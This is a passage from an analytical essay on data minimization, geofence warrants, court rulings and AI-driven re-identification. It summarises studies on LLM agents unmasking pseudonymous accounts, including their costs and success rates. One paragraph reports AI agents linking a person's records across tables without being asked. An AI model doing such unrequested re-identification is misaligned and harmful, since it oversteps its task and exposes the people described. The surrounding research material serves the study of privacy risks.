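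The warrant barely explained how the police should choose whom to look at more closely. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that they first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. The further data still revealed trips by three of the nine to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

In a brief to the Supreme Court, Google (2026) described other warrants that were far broader. One covered 489 acres of Albuquerque and more than 3,000 users, over a thousand of whom were attending a funeral service at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. The main suspect was not among the 3,000, because he had never turned Location History on. The police withdrew the warrant after Google challenged it in court. If Google had complied, the police would have had location data on a large part of a religious community, and with AI they could have analysed 3,000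 people's movements about as easily as 19.

Google says it has objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022, and that in over 2,500 of those cases the police never replied. The police evidently did not consider many of the requests important enough to defend. But judges had already signed the warrants before Google's lawyers stopped them.

### Google empties its database

In December 2023 Google announced that it would store Location History on each user's own phone. If users chose to back it up online, Google would encrypt the backup so that no one else, including Google, could read it. For people turning the feature on for the first time, the default period before automatic deletion would fall from 18 months to three, according to Google's *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps*.

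The change took about a year and a half. By July 2025, Google had deleted all the Location History on its servers or moved it to users' devices. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this data, and the federal government, which was defending the Virginia warrant, accepted this claim.

Moving the data off Google's servers mattered more than shortening the deletion period. If Google had kept the records on its servers and deleted them after three months, it would still have had Chatrie's when the Virginia police applied for their warrant, 25 days after the robbery. London's eight-week limit on travel card journeys would also have been too long. A deletion deadline blocks only the demands made after it passes, and police investigating a recent crime often make theirs sooner. A short deadline does more to stop a government from looking back over years of someone's life.

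No data minimization law required Google to move the data. Irish regulators were already investigating how long Google kept location records, and that investigation led to the 2026 fine. But they had not ordered it to store the records on phones. Google presented the change as a way to give users more control. It may also have welcomed an end to the thousands of warrants it received each year.

Google made this choice itself, so it could reverse it. Geoghegan had reason to be wary of its promises. In July 2022 Google said it would soon start deleting records of visits to abortion clinics and other sensitive medical facilities shortly after each visit. About a year and a half later, the advocacy group Accountable Tech found that Google had kept records of abortion clinic visits in about half of the group's tests.

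### What police can still get

The police can seize a suspect's phone and get a warrant to search it, and the location record may still be there. But they have to know whose phone to take, so storing the data on phones protects people in a crowd much better than it protects someone the police already suspect.

EFF, a US digital rights group, pointed out in 2023 that Google holds other location data, which police can still demand for a particular user. Police can also use a keyword warrant, which requires Google to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase or address.

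Phone companies are the obvious alternative for police who can no longer search Google's data. In a "tower dump", a company gives the police a list of every phone that connected to a particular cell tower during a certain period. The phone location records in *Carpenter*, a 2018 case, placed a phone in an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The geofence circle in Virginia covered less than three hundredths of a square mile. A tower dump could therefore cover an area roughly five to 150 times as large, so police may end up collecting less precise information about many more innocent people.

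Apps are another source of location data. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect customers' precise location and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep the data. Police have also sent geofence warrants to Uber, Lyft and Snapchat, although a federal judge wrote in 2025 that Google was the only company known to have responded. Apple reported receiving geofence requests in the first half of 2022 but said it had no such data to give, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Latest Transparency Report Includes Geofence Requests From U.S. Government* (2023). Agencies can still buy location data from brokers.

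### What the Supreme Court decided

*SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026), a summary for federal defence lawyers, explains that Chatrie pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal over the location data, and was sentenced to 141 months. The trial judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. An appeals panel then held that there had been no search. The full appeals court split seven to seven on that question.

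On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. The government had argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as one, and that Chatrie had given the data to Google voluntarily. Justice Elena Kagan answered for the majority that even two hours can show who went to a psychiatrist or a political rally. A short time limit also does little to restrain police who can choose any two hours from a record of everything. And in her view, people who use ordinary phone services do not agree to share their movements with the government.

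Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. He considered the location record Chatrie's property, which Google was storing for him.

The court left the appeals court to decide whether the search was lawful, which depends on whether the police had good enough grounds at each of the three steps and whether the warrant was specific enough. By October 2026 the appeals court had scheduled a new hearing (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026). Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor would already have ruled the second and third steps unconstitutional. The law professor Orin Kerr took the opposite side in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), arguing that a geofence warrant can be valid if it is narrow enough in time and area.

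Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, complained that the court was ruling on a "now-obsolete" procedure and that its decision would not help Chatrie. He is probably right about Chatrie, because the good-faith exception will most likely keep the evidence admissible, as the UNC School of Government also expects. But the ruling matters for everyone else whose location data a company still stores.

### A warrant rule and an empty database

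The ruling and Google's storage change protect people in different situations:

| Situation | Warrant rule | Empty database |
|---|---|---|
| Police want a list of everyone at a rally | A judge should refuse unless there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime | The company has no list |
| Police have a valid warrant for a robbery | They get the data | They get nothing from the company |
| Police go to another company | The rule still applies | No protection |
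| The company starts collecting again | The rule still applies | No protection for new data |
| A government ignores the courts | No protection | Old records stay out of reach |

The strictness of a warrant rule depends on the judges who apply it. In a Virginia robbery case, a magistrate approved a warrant that let the police choose whom to investigate further. A higher judge found the fault nearly three years after the robbery, long after the police had seen the data. The rule also has exceptions, such as emergencies.

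Deleting data, as when London's travel records were erased, protects people even from a government that controls the courts, because it can't seize records that no longer exist. However, such a government could seize phones on a large scale.

### Signal's answers to subpoenas

The messaging app Signal, run by a US non-profit, is designed to hold almost no data. It encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and it avoids keeping records of who talks to whom.

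In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded information from Signal about two phone numbers, including names, addresses and details of the users' contacts. Only one of the numbers had a Signal account, and the only information the company had to hand over was when the user created the account and when it last connected to the service. Federal prosecutors in California sent a similar subpoena in 2021 and got the same two kinds of information. Signal published both demands and its replies.

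A list of a person's contacts can be more useful than their messages for mapping an opposition movement. A phone company can supply such a list for ordinary calls, but Signal cannot for its users. Signal's protection still has the same weak point as Google's new storage, because anyone with access to an unlocked phone can read the messages still on it.

### When the law forbids deletion

A government can also make companies keep data. European countries have done this with phone records, for six years in Italy's case, and could do the same with messaging apps. When Sweden considered a law in 2025 that would have made Signal store messages, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said it would leave the country rather than comply. Leaving would have kept the data from the Swedish police but also left Swedes without the app.

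Courts can order companies to keep data in individual cases. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted, which it normally erased within 30 days. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced its articles. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, but a second judge upheld the order.

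The order affected people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Someone who asked ChatGPT about an illness or a plan to join a strike, and then deleted the conversation, had no practical way to make OpenAI erase it. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. The judge wanted the logs for a copyright case, but police can seek a warrant for such logs once a company has them.

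The order did not cover some business customers because, under their agreements, OpenAI never stored their conversations. A court can easily suspend a 30-day deletion schedule because the data already exist. Preserving data that a system discards as soon as it answers is harder, although a court or legislature could still order the company to change the system.

In July 2026, the Times and other news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also alleged that OpenAI had built a separate database of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the Times sued, according to a Ukrainian account of the filing, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). If so, a user who deletes a chat can't be sure that no other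 copy exists.

### Crimes that go unsolved

Keeping data from the police can make crimes harder to solve, as the robbery in Virginia shows. The police had witnesses and video but had not identified the robber after more than three weeks. Alito listed evidence that the location data may have led them to, including a gun matching the robber's, nearly $100,000 in cash with bands signed by the bank teller, and Chatrie's confession. If the same robbery happened today, a warrant for Google's Location History would produce nothing. A tower dump might still identify the robber, especially if he really was on a call, but its location data is much less precise.

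It is hard to say how many crimes would go unsolved, because the Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work, and Google's figures count requests rather than convictions. If only one in twenty of the 11,554 warrants in 2020 had solved a crime, that would still be almost 580 crimes. Some of the victims would have had no other realistic chance of seeing the offender caught.

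Location data can also clear people. Someone the police wrongly suspect can still use the record on their own phone to show they were somewhere else, if they turned the feature on and the record hasn't expired.

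## How much can AI infer from the data that remains?

Minimization rules let an organisation keep whatever data its purpose requires. AI can get more out of those data in two ways. Re-identification links data without a name to the person they describe. Trait inference draws conclusions that are not in the data, such as a guess at someone's age from the way they write. Skilled investigators could do both long before AI, but they needed hours for each person, so AI's biggest effect may be to reduce the labour required.

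### Why a few facts identify someone

The United States has about 340 million people. Suppose a record without a name gives a person's city, job, year of birth and sex. If one American in 500 lives in that city, 680,000 people fit. If one in 1,000 has the job, 680 are left, and a birth year shared by one person in 80 leaves eight or nine. Sex halves that to about four:

340,000,000 × 1/500 × 1/1,000 × 1/80 × 1/2 = 4.25

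One more fact that is true of about one person in ten, such as being left-handed, would probably leave only the right person.

The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, but they seldom are. If the job is ten times as common in that city as in the whole country, about 43 people fit instead of four. If nine in ten people who do the job are women, the same facts fit about eight people when the person is a woman, but only one when the person is a man. People with unusual combinations of traits are the easiest to identify. Among chief executives, for example, a 30-year-old woman is easier to identify than a 50-year-old man, according to *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of software that anonymises text.

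Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified if fewer than five people in the US population are likely to share the known facts. By that standard, the record with four matches is not anonymous. Britain uses a similar threshold for health data. The GDPR has no fixed number, and its test is whether anyone is "reasonably likely" to identify the person, directly or indirectly.

Researchers knew about this problem well before language models. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans, though Philippe Golle later recalculated the figure as 63%. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had published without names and matched some of them to public reviews on IMDb. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate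 places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

De Montjoye's result applies to travel cards. Each journey has a start and an end, so two journeys on one of Denmark's "anonymous" Rejsekort cards give four places and times. Once Transport for London has separated journeys from cards, each record has at most two places and times. In either case, someone who wants to name the traveler still needs a second source, such as a witness or a calendar, that connects the traveler to some of the same points.

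### Rebuilding records from totals

An organisation can also keep only totals and averages, which usually don't count as personal data. But if it publishes enough of them, other people can work out the individual records. Suppose a statistics office publishes that one man and two women live on a block, with an average age of 40 and a median age of 30, and that the women's average age is 30. The three ages add up to 120 and the women's to 60, so the man is 60. If the women's ages differed, the median would be the older woman's age, which would be over 30, so both women are 30.

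The US Census Bureau tried this on its own tables from the 2010 census, using a computer to solve the equations. It rebuilt a record for each of the country's 308 million residents, and 46% of these matched a real record exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. When the bureau linked the rebuilt records to commercial data with names, it confirmed the identity of about 52 million people. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that chance could explain many of the matches. The bureau still added random noise to its 2020 tables, which makes the equations unreliable but also the figures for small places less accurate.

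### Finding the person behind an account

The older methods needed tables of ratings, dates or locations, but language models can work from ordinary writing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and on Reddit, a much larger collection of forums.

To check the answers, the researchers used 338 Hacker News users whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, which carry real names. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the users' profiles and gave the profiles to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67% recall), wrongly named 25, and declined to name nearly all of the others. Of the names it gave, 90% were right (90% precision). The agent cost between $1 and $4 per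 profile.

In a larger test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set each method's threshold for naming someone so that 99% of its matches would be correct. At that threshold, a method adapted from the Netflix study found 0.1% of the people, and the language models found 45.1%. Most of the gain came from having a model compare the most likely candidates in detail, since ranking accounts by overall similarity found only 4.4%.

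Lermen and colleagues warn that their test profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their career history have little reason to hide where they work, and those details remain in their comments after the link is removed. A dissident who posts carefully would give away less. The researchers also tested their agent on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with scientists. They judged that it correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, but they could not confirm this.

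### More candidates, less text

Lermen and colleagues measured how identification depends on the number of people who might have written a post and on how much of each person's writing an organisation holds. A data minimization rule can reduce only the second. To test the effect of the amount of writing, they took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in several forums, split each user's film comments into two profiles by forum, and had the models match the profiles. The table shows how many people the models identified at 90% precision.

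| Test | Condition | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 1,000 candidate accounts | 68.3% |
| Hacker News | 10,000 candidate accounts | 63.2% |
| Hacker News | 89,000 candidate accounts | 55.2% |
| Reddit films | 10 or more films in both profiles | 48.1% |
| Reddit films | 5 to 9 films | 23.2% |
| Reddit films | 2 to 4 films | 8.4% |
| Reddit films | 1 film | 3.1% |

Adding more candidates gave people surprisingly little protection. With 89 times as many candidates, the models still found most of the people they had found before. If the trend continued to 100 million accounts, they would find about 27%, though the researchers tested far fewer accounts than that.

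Having less text made a much bigger difference. The models identified only 3% of people whose two profiles had one film in common, and about 15 times that share of people with ten or more. This is the most direct evidence that minimization can work against AI, but it compares different people. Someone who discusses ten films in two places may have more distinctive tastes, so deleting nine of the films might not lower that person's risk to 3%.

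AI also makes small amounts of data more useful. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix experiment with AI agents and pools of 1,000 users. Given eight slightly inaccurate ratings, both GPT-5 and the original method identified nearly everyone. Given only two, GPT-5 identified 79.2% of users and the original method identified 56.0% at its standard setting, although Claude 4.5 did no better than the original. So some models improve most on the original method when records are sparse, as minimization is supposed to make them.

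#### Does old data matter?

Storage limitation removes old data, but facts that identify people, such as their city, profession and hobbies, often stay the same for longer than a typical retention period. Lermen and colleagues split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and searched for each user's later part among 10,000 candidates. They matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

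Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, ran a test closer to a retention limit. They assumed that a chatbot company knows who wrote its older conversations and tries to recognise the same people in new ones that arrive without names. In a set of coding conversations, the researchers recognised 50–75% of about 30 known users in at least one new conversation. In a set of general conversations, they recognised up to about 10% of 500 to 1,500 users. At this setting, they also mistook 10% of unknown users for known ones.

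Older conversations were less useful for recognising people, and adding more of them did not necessarily help, partly because it brought in more candidates. A company that deletes its oldest conversations first therefore loses the least useful ones. A retention limit would stop the company from recognising people in new chats only if it were short enough to remove recent conversations too.

### Removing names is not enough

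Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a language model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, so they knew whom each interview described. They then tested how often fifteen AI set-ups could identify these people, and the best five each named 47–48% of them. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

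The researchers then tried to protect a sample of 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had identified the person. Standard software that masks names, places and organisations lowered the average success rate from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. A role, a project and a period of time can together identify someone without a name. Removing the passages that a specially trained model marked as risky, about 2.6% of the text, lowered the average to 35%. Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well, but an organisation that needs accurate records can't do that.

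These people all had public web pages, and Wen and Li say their figures are not an estimate for the whole population. When they searched for the people behind all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, most of them with ordinary workers, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. A stronger model than the small one they used for that search might find more, but the risk for someone with little about them online is probably closer to 3% than to 48%.

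Ko and colleagues found that an AI agent may identify people even when nobody asks it to. They gave agents two small tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. When they asked only for a routine analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, an agent using Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70–80% of cases, and one using GPT-5 did so in 0–25%. An analyst could therefore breach purpose limitation without intending to.

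Ko and colleagues also tested search histories that the internet company AOL had published without names in 2006. They selected 40 that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and their agent identified 10 of the people. It identified only one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations. A government that can link a search history to a name could use that person's queries about a debt, an illness or a divorce to put pressure on them.

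### Traits that people never disclosed

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked language models to infer eight traits from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was right 85.5% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 63% for income to 98% for sex. It correctly guessed, for example, that one person lived in Melbourne from their complaint about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. After the researchers removed every place, date, organisation and similar detail that a commercial tool could find, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

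The researchers had no independent record of the users' traits, so they inferred them by reading the profiles, with the help of search engines, and scored the models only on traits they were quite certain about. The 85.5% score therefore shows that GPT-4 could nearly match a careful reader where the text contained good clues, but it doesn't measure how often a model would be right about someone who gave few clues.

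The eight traits include location, occupation, age and sex, the same kinds of facts that narrowed 340 million people down to four. AI can therefore infer the facts needed to re-identify someone. But if GPT-4's mistakes on these four traits were independent, it would get all four right for only about 47% of the people.

A program with a high overall score can also be much less accurate for some groups than for others. If 80% of the people on a forum were White, a program that always guessed "White" would be right 80% of the time but would never recognise anyone else. A government that used software to look for members of a minority could therefore find it much less accurate than its overall score.

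Software can also sort people by a trait without stating a guess about it. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had stated their own traits in a survey, and asked three models to recommend some of the posts. When the models saw only the text, they were on average more likely to recommend posts by people over 65, and more likely to recommend posts by people on the political left or right than by people in the centre. The age difference arose partly because older people wrote more about the news, which the models recommended more often. An employer or a ministry could therefore delete every field on age and politics and still have software that treats people differently by both.

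### The fall in cost

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mostly use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the important change is the lower cost. Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 inferred traits 240 times as fast as human readers, at about a hundredth of the cost.

Suppose an investigator who earns $50 an hour needs four hours to find the person behind an account. Investigating a million accounts would cost $200 million and take about 2,000 investigators a full year. An AI agent that costs $1 to $4 per account could go through the same million for $1 million to $4 million, which is within the budget of a city police force. The agent would fail to identify many of the account holders, and its total cost doesn't include obtaining the data.

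At $2 an account, a government can try to unmask everyone who criticised it anonymously, then decide whom to investigate. No data protection law guaranteed that unmasking people would stay expensive, and AI will probably keep getting cheaper.

### When the match is wrong

A method with 90% precision names the wrong person in one out of ten answers. If the Hacker News result held for 100,000 accounts, the agent would correctly identify the people behind about 67,000 and link roughly 7,400 to the wrong people. Wen and Li found that when a model had the right name in its search results but chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

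Precision, the share of the software's attributions that are correct, can be much lower when most of the authors are not in the database. Suppose the software correctly names 45% of the authors in its database, misnames 0.5% of them, and wrongly names somebody for 1% of the authors who are not in it. If all 100,000 authors are in the database, it names 45,000 correctly and 500 wrongly, so its precision is about 99%. If only 1,000 are in it, the software names 450 correctly and 995 wrongly, and its precision falls to 31%.

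An operator can require more confidence before accepting a name. Lermen and colleagues estimated that this would still find about 9% of the identifiable users at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. But the operator has to know how rare matches are to choose the right confidence threshold, and a ministry with a list of anonymous critics would not know that.

A false match can do serious harm before anyone corrects it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a man who stole watches from a shop. Williams could point out that he didn't look like the man in the video, but someone wrongly identified as the author of an anonymous post would find it harder to prove they didn't write it.

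Courts that insist on evidence can catch some of the errors in AI inferences. But a government that only wants to frighten its critics may not mind these errors, because people who see the police sometimes arrest the wrong person may decide to say nothing.

### Which kinds of minimization still help

Storing less detail makes people harder to identify, especially for facts such as age and place. If the record at the start gave a decade of birth instead of a year, about 43 people would fit it instead of four. If it also replaced the city with a region of ten times the population, about 425 would. Reducing detail helps less with location histories. De Montjoye and colleagues found that making the places or times ten times less precise lowers the share of people who are unique in the data by only about a fifth.

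Shorter histories also help, as the film results suggest, and may limit what a model can infer about someone's personal traits. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that these inferences may accumulate over repeated interactions. An organisation can get some of the same benefit by splitting up the history, as Transport for London does with journeys. Where it needs only a few facts, it can ask for them in fixed categories instead of collecting free text, which is very hard to anonymise.

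Re-identification also requires something to match the anonymous data against, so limits on databases of named people matter. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked an AI agent to list 20 people who might have written a news article. The list included the true author in 1.2% of tests when the agent had to find candidates by searching the web, and in 78.1% when the researchers first gave it a database of journalists and their earlier articles. A purpose limitation rule that keeps such databases separate could therefore prevent many matches, unless a government can buy or merge them.

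Better AI should also bring more data under the rules, because data count as anonymous under the GDPR only while identification is not reasonably likely. Krčo and colleagues note that organisations should consider language models when they assess that likelihood, under recent British guidance. A company that stored "anonymised" interviews in 2020 may now hold personal data, which it must delete when it no longer needs the data. It may not know that the interviews have become identifiable unless it tests its files with current models.

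Data minimization does little to protect what people publish themselves. Anyone can read Hacker News comments and LinkedIn pages, and a government can copy them today and analyze them when a better model comes out.

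## What does minimization mean when a model is trained?

A pizza service needs one address per order, and an inspector can easily check whether it asks for more. A company that trains a general-purpose language model can't specify in advance what data it needs. People will use the model to translate letters, write software or ask about an illness. The company cannot foresee most of these uses, and almost any text might help with one of them.

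Asking whether one person's data are necessary does not settle the question either. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). If one person wrote 100,000 of those tokens, their share was one part in 150 million. That person's writing was unnecessary, because the models would have worked just as well without it. But the same is true of almost everyone else whose writing Meta used, and Meta could not have built the models if it had left all of them out.

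In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court considered the whole collection of data instead of each person's share. It held that training undoubtedly requires large amounts of data, that Meta could not reliably anonymise all of them, and that no milder method would work as well. This was a preliminary ruling on an urgent application, but its reasoning seems to set no limit on how much data a company may use.

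### A rule for when to stop

Some researchers have tried to turn "necessary" into something a developer can calculate. In *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021) base this on how a model's errors fall as its training data grow. The model performs poorly with very little data, then its errors fall steadily until more data hardly help. They argue that a company would struggle to justify collecting personal data beyond this point under the GDPR, because the extra data no longer serve the purpose they were collected for.

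Their method, called FIDO, works in a loop. The company collects a batch of data, trains the model on samples of different sizes, and measures the errors on data it has set aside. It then fits a curve to the results to predict how much the model would improve with more data. If the predicted gain is too small, the company stops. Otherwise it collects another batch.

The curve is a power law, in which the error E depends on the number of records n:

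E(n) = a / n^b

The fit supplies a and b. Adding one more unit of data lowers the error by about a × b / n^(b+1), so the company should stop once

a × b / n^(b+1) ≤ t

where t is the smallest improvement that justifies collecting more.

Suppose an online shop predicts what its customers will buy. Its error rate is 40% divided by the square root of n, with n in thousands of records, so a is 40 and b is 0.5. With 100,000 records, the error rate is 4%, and another thousand records would lower it by about 0.02 percentage points. If t is 0.02, the shop must stop at 100,000 records. To halve the error rate to 2%, it would need 400,000 records, which the rule allows only if t is 0.0025 or lower.

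Shanmugam and colleagues tested their method on film ratings and reviews of local businesses. A tenth of the data was enough to get past the phase where the model performs poorly. They also found that common ways of fitting the curve systematically overestimate the benefit of more data, which would lead a company to collect too much. FIDO therefore fits a separate power law to each phase.

Averages can hide effects on individuals. For some users, collecting more data made the model's predictions worse. When software chose which data to request next, it could take a large share from a small group of people. The GDPR also requires data to be "adequate", and the paper notes that this can require collecting more data, for example about underrepresented groups.

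The rule works best when a system has one job and one measure of success, as a film recommender does. A general-purpose model may stop improving at English grammar while still improving at Estonian or medicine, so the developer can nearly always name a task for which more data would help. The point of diminishing returns also rises as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers make the best use of extra computing power by increasing model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. A company that can afford a larger model can therefore show that it needs more text.

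Somebody also has to choose the threshold t, because the GDPR doesn't specify one. A company with a billion users will find a much smaller improvement worthwhile than a shop would, so if companies chose their own thresholds, the largest could justify collecting the most data.

### Less detail about each person

An organisation can also keep all its records but store less in each. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of minimization techniques for machine learning, calls this vertical minimization. It includes leaving out a field, replacing an exact age with an age range, and slightly altering the values. Horizontal minimization means using fewer records, which is roughly what a stopping rule achieves. Using fewer records reduces the number of people at risk but does not protect those whose records remain. The survey also covers "transformative" techniques, which turn a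 record into something people cannot read, such as a list of numbers that encodes a patient's data.

Abigail Goldsteen and colleagues at IBM developed a vertical method in *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2020). Suppose a bank has trained a model to assess loan applications. The method groups applicants who get similar predictions by fitting a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to the model's predictions. If the tree's only questions about age are whether an applicant is under 25 or over 60, the bank can ask new applicants for one of three age bands instead of a date of birth. The bank then checks how often the coarser data changes the model's predictions, and restores some detail if they change too much.

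This reduces the data that people must give a finished model, but the bank still needs detailed records to train it. Data about the target are an important part of what a surveillance operator needs, so the method could help. A transit company might find that its fraud software needs only the hour of a journey, but an interior ministry looking for people who attended the same meeting would probably need the minute.

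#### Who removes the data

Staab and colleagues use the example of a hospital that wants to predict a disease and pays a cloud company to train the model. Patients can withhold some data or make it less precise before sending it. The hospital can remove fields before it passes the records on. The cloud company can train the model in a way that makes a patient's record harder to extract from it. Each later measure requires patients to trust everyone who handled the data before that point.

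If the concern is concentration of power, people may need protection from the organisation that trains the model. Measures it takes on its own servers protect people against hackers and outside users, but the organisation still has everything it collected.

Federated learning trains a model partly on people's own devices, which send back changes to the model instead of people's records. It can work well as minimization, but the organisation still gets the model. A company could in principle use it to train software to recognise signs of political dissent without ever storing anyone's messages.

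### Smaller datasets can still expose people

In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) tested whether a minimized dataset protects the people in it. They treated minimization as an optimization problem, in which a program deletes as many individual entries as it can without making the model's predictions worse by more than a set amount. The program can delete different facts about different people, such as one customer's age and another's job.

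One test used financial data on 11,162 customers from a bank's telephone marketing campaign. Keeping only three of every 16 entries in the training data (18.75%) reduced the model's accuracy by 2%. Keeping one in 16 reduced it by 5%, so most of the data the bank had collected was unnecessary for this prediction.

Ganesh and colleagues then considered an attacker who steals the smaller dataset and tries to fill in the deleted entries or match the records to named people in another dataset. They concluded that minimization as the law describes it does not necessarily provide the privacy people expect, because facts about a person are often correlated. If a file leaves out someone's occupation but keeps their employer, education and income, an attacker can often guess the occupation. In a test with images of handwritten digits, a standard statistical method restored much of what the program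 had deleted.

The facts a model can do without are often implied by other facts, so they are also easy to guess. A program that deletes whatever the model does not need may therefore delete the entries whose removal protects people least. The researchers got better results when they changed the programs to account for privacy as well as size. They used small datasets and simple models, so their percentages are weak evidence about large language models, but facts about people are correlated in large datasets too.

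The bank result also weakens the case for minimization as a limit on power. If removing four fifths of a model's training data lowers its accuracy by only 2%, a law that requires the removal would leave the bank able to make nearly the same predictions about its customers. The people whose records the bank deletes may still benefit.

### A strict or a flexible test

Lawyers disagree about how much of the duty still applies in machine learning. Michèle Finck, a legal scholar, and Asia Biega, a computer scientist, argue in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) that both principles can still work because data-driven systems could use much less data than they do, though they also describe practical obstacles. Both also co-wrote the FIDO paper, which cites their earlier work on the lack of precise technical definitions and lists questions the law has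 not settled, such as whether minimization obliges a company to replace names with codes, or to prefer ordinary data to sensitive data when either would do.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank based at the law firm Hunton and funded partly by member companies, wants regulators to apply the test more flexibly. In *Applying Data Protection Principles to Generative AI* (2024), it argues that minimization depends on context and should not rule out large datasets if a developer needs them to build a good model. A model trained on too little data may be inaccurate or biased, and the smaller dataset does not benefit the people affected by the model's errors.

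The two sides agree on some points. Finck and Biega do not want a fixed cap on data, and both sides accept that fairness can require more data about some groups. Their disagreement matters most when a developer says its purpose is to build the best possible model. Under a flexible test, any data that might improve the model could pass. But European regulators said in 2013 that purposes such as "improving users' experience" or "future research" are usually too vague, and "a better model" seems no more precise.

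The European Data Protection Board took a position between the two in December 2024. It accepted that developers can have a legitimate interest in training on personal data, but said that regulators should consider whether the amount is proportionate and whether the developer could achieve its aim with less. Under Article 5(2), the developer has to show that it meets this test. Large developers could produce much of the evidence, because they routinely train small models to predict how a large one will perform. They could train small models with and without a particular source of personal data, such as private forum posts, and show a regulator the difference in performance. A flexible test that required such evidence would constrain developers somewhat, but if the evidence isn't required, a developer only has to say that more data are better.

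### What Ireland asked AI developers to change

Ireland's Data Protection Commission deals with many AI developers before they launch a product. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss their plans with the regulator before processing personal data. These discussions became much more common over the period, partly because of generative AI. The regulator's observations cover data minimization, transparency, the legal basis for using data, the right to object, children and automated decisions.

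Several of the changes the regulator obtained are public. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the regulator said it had not received enough information. Google launched Bard a month later with clearer information and more controls for users. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts at the regulator's request. Before going ahead in May 2025, Meta gave people more notice and an easier objection form. It also agreed to remove identifying details, filter the training data and block some personal information from the model's answers.

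The regulator had to go further with X, asking Ireland's High Court in August 2024 to stop the company from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to keep about twelve weeks of posts, collected between 7 May and 1 August, out of the training data.

Most of these changes gave people information or a way to refuse. Filtering and removing identifying details come closer to minimization, but neither limited the total amount of data. Objections protect the people who make them but have little effect on the model. If 5% of the online shop's 400,000 customers opted out, its model's error rate would rise from 2% to about 2.05%. The travel-tracking company's predictions also stayed about as accurate after the GDPR let people refuse tracking.

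A voluntary process can also change a product before launch, while an inquiry can take years. The inquiry into Google's location records took six. But companies cooperate partly because the regulator could otherwise open an inquiry or go to court. Those powers depend on the underlying law, which the EU may soon change.

### The Digital Omnibus

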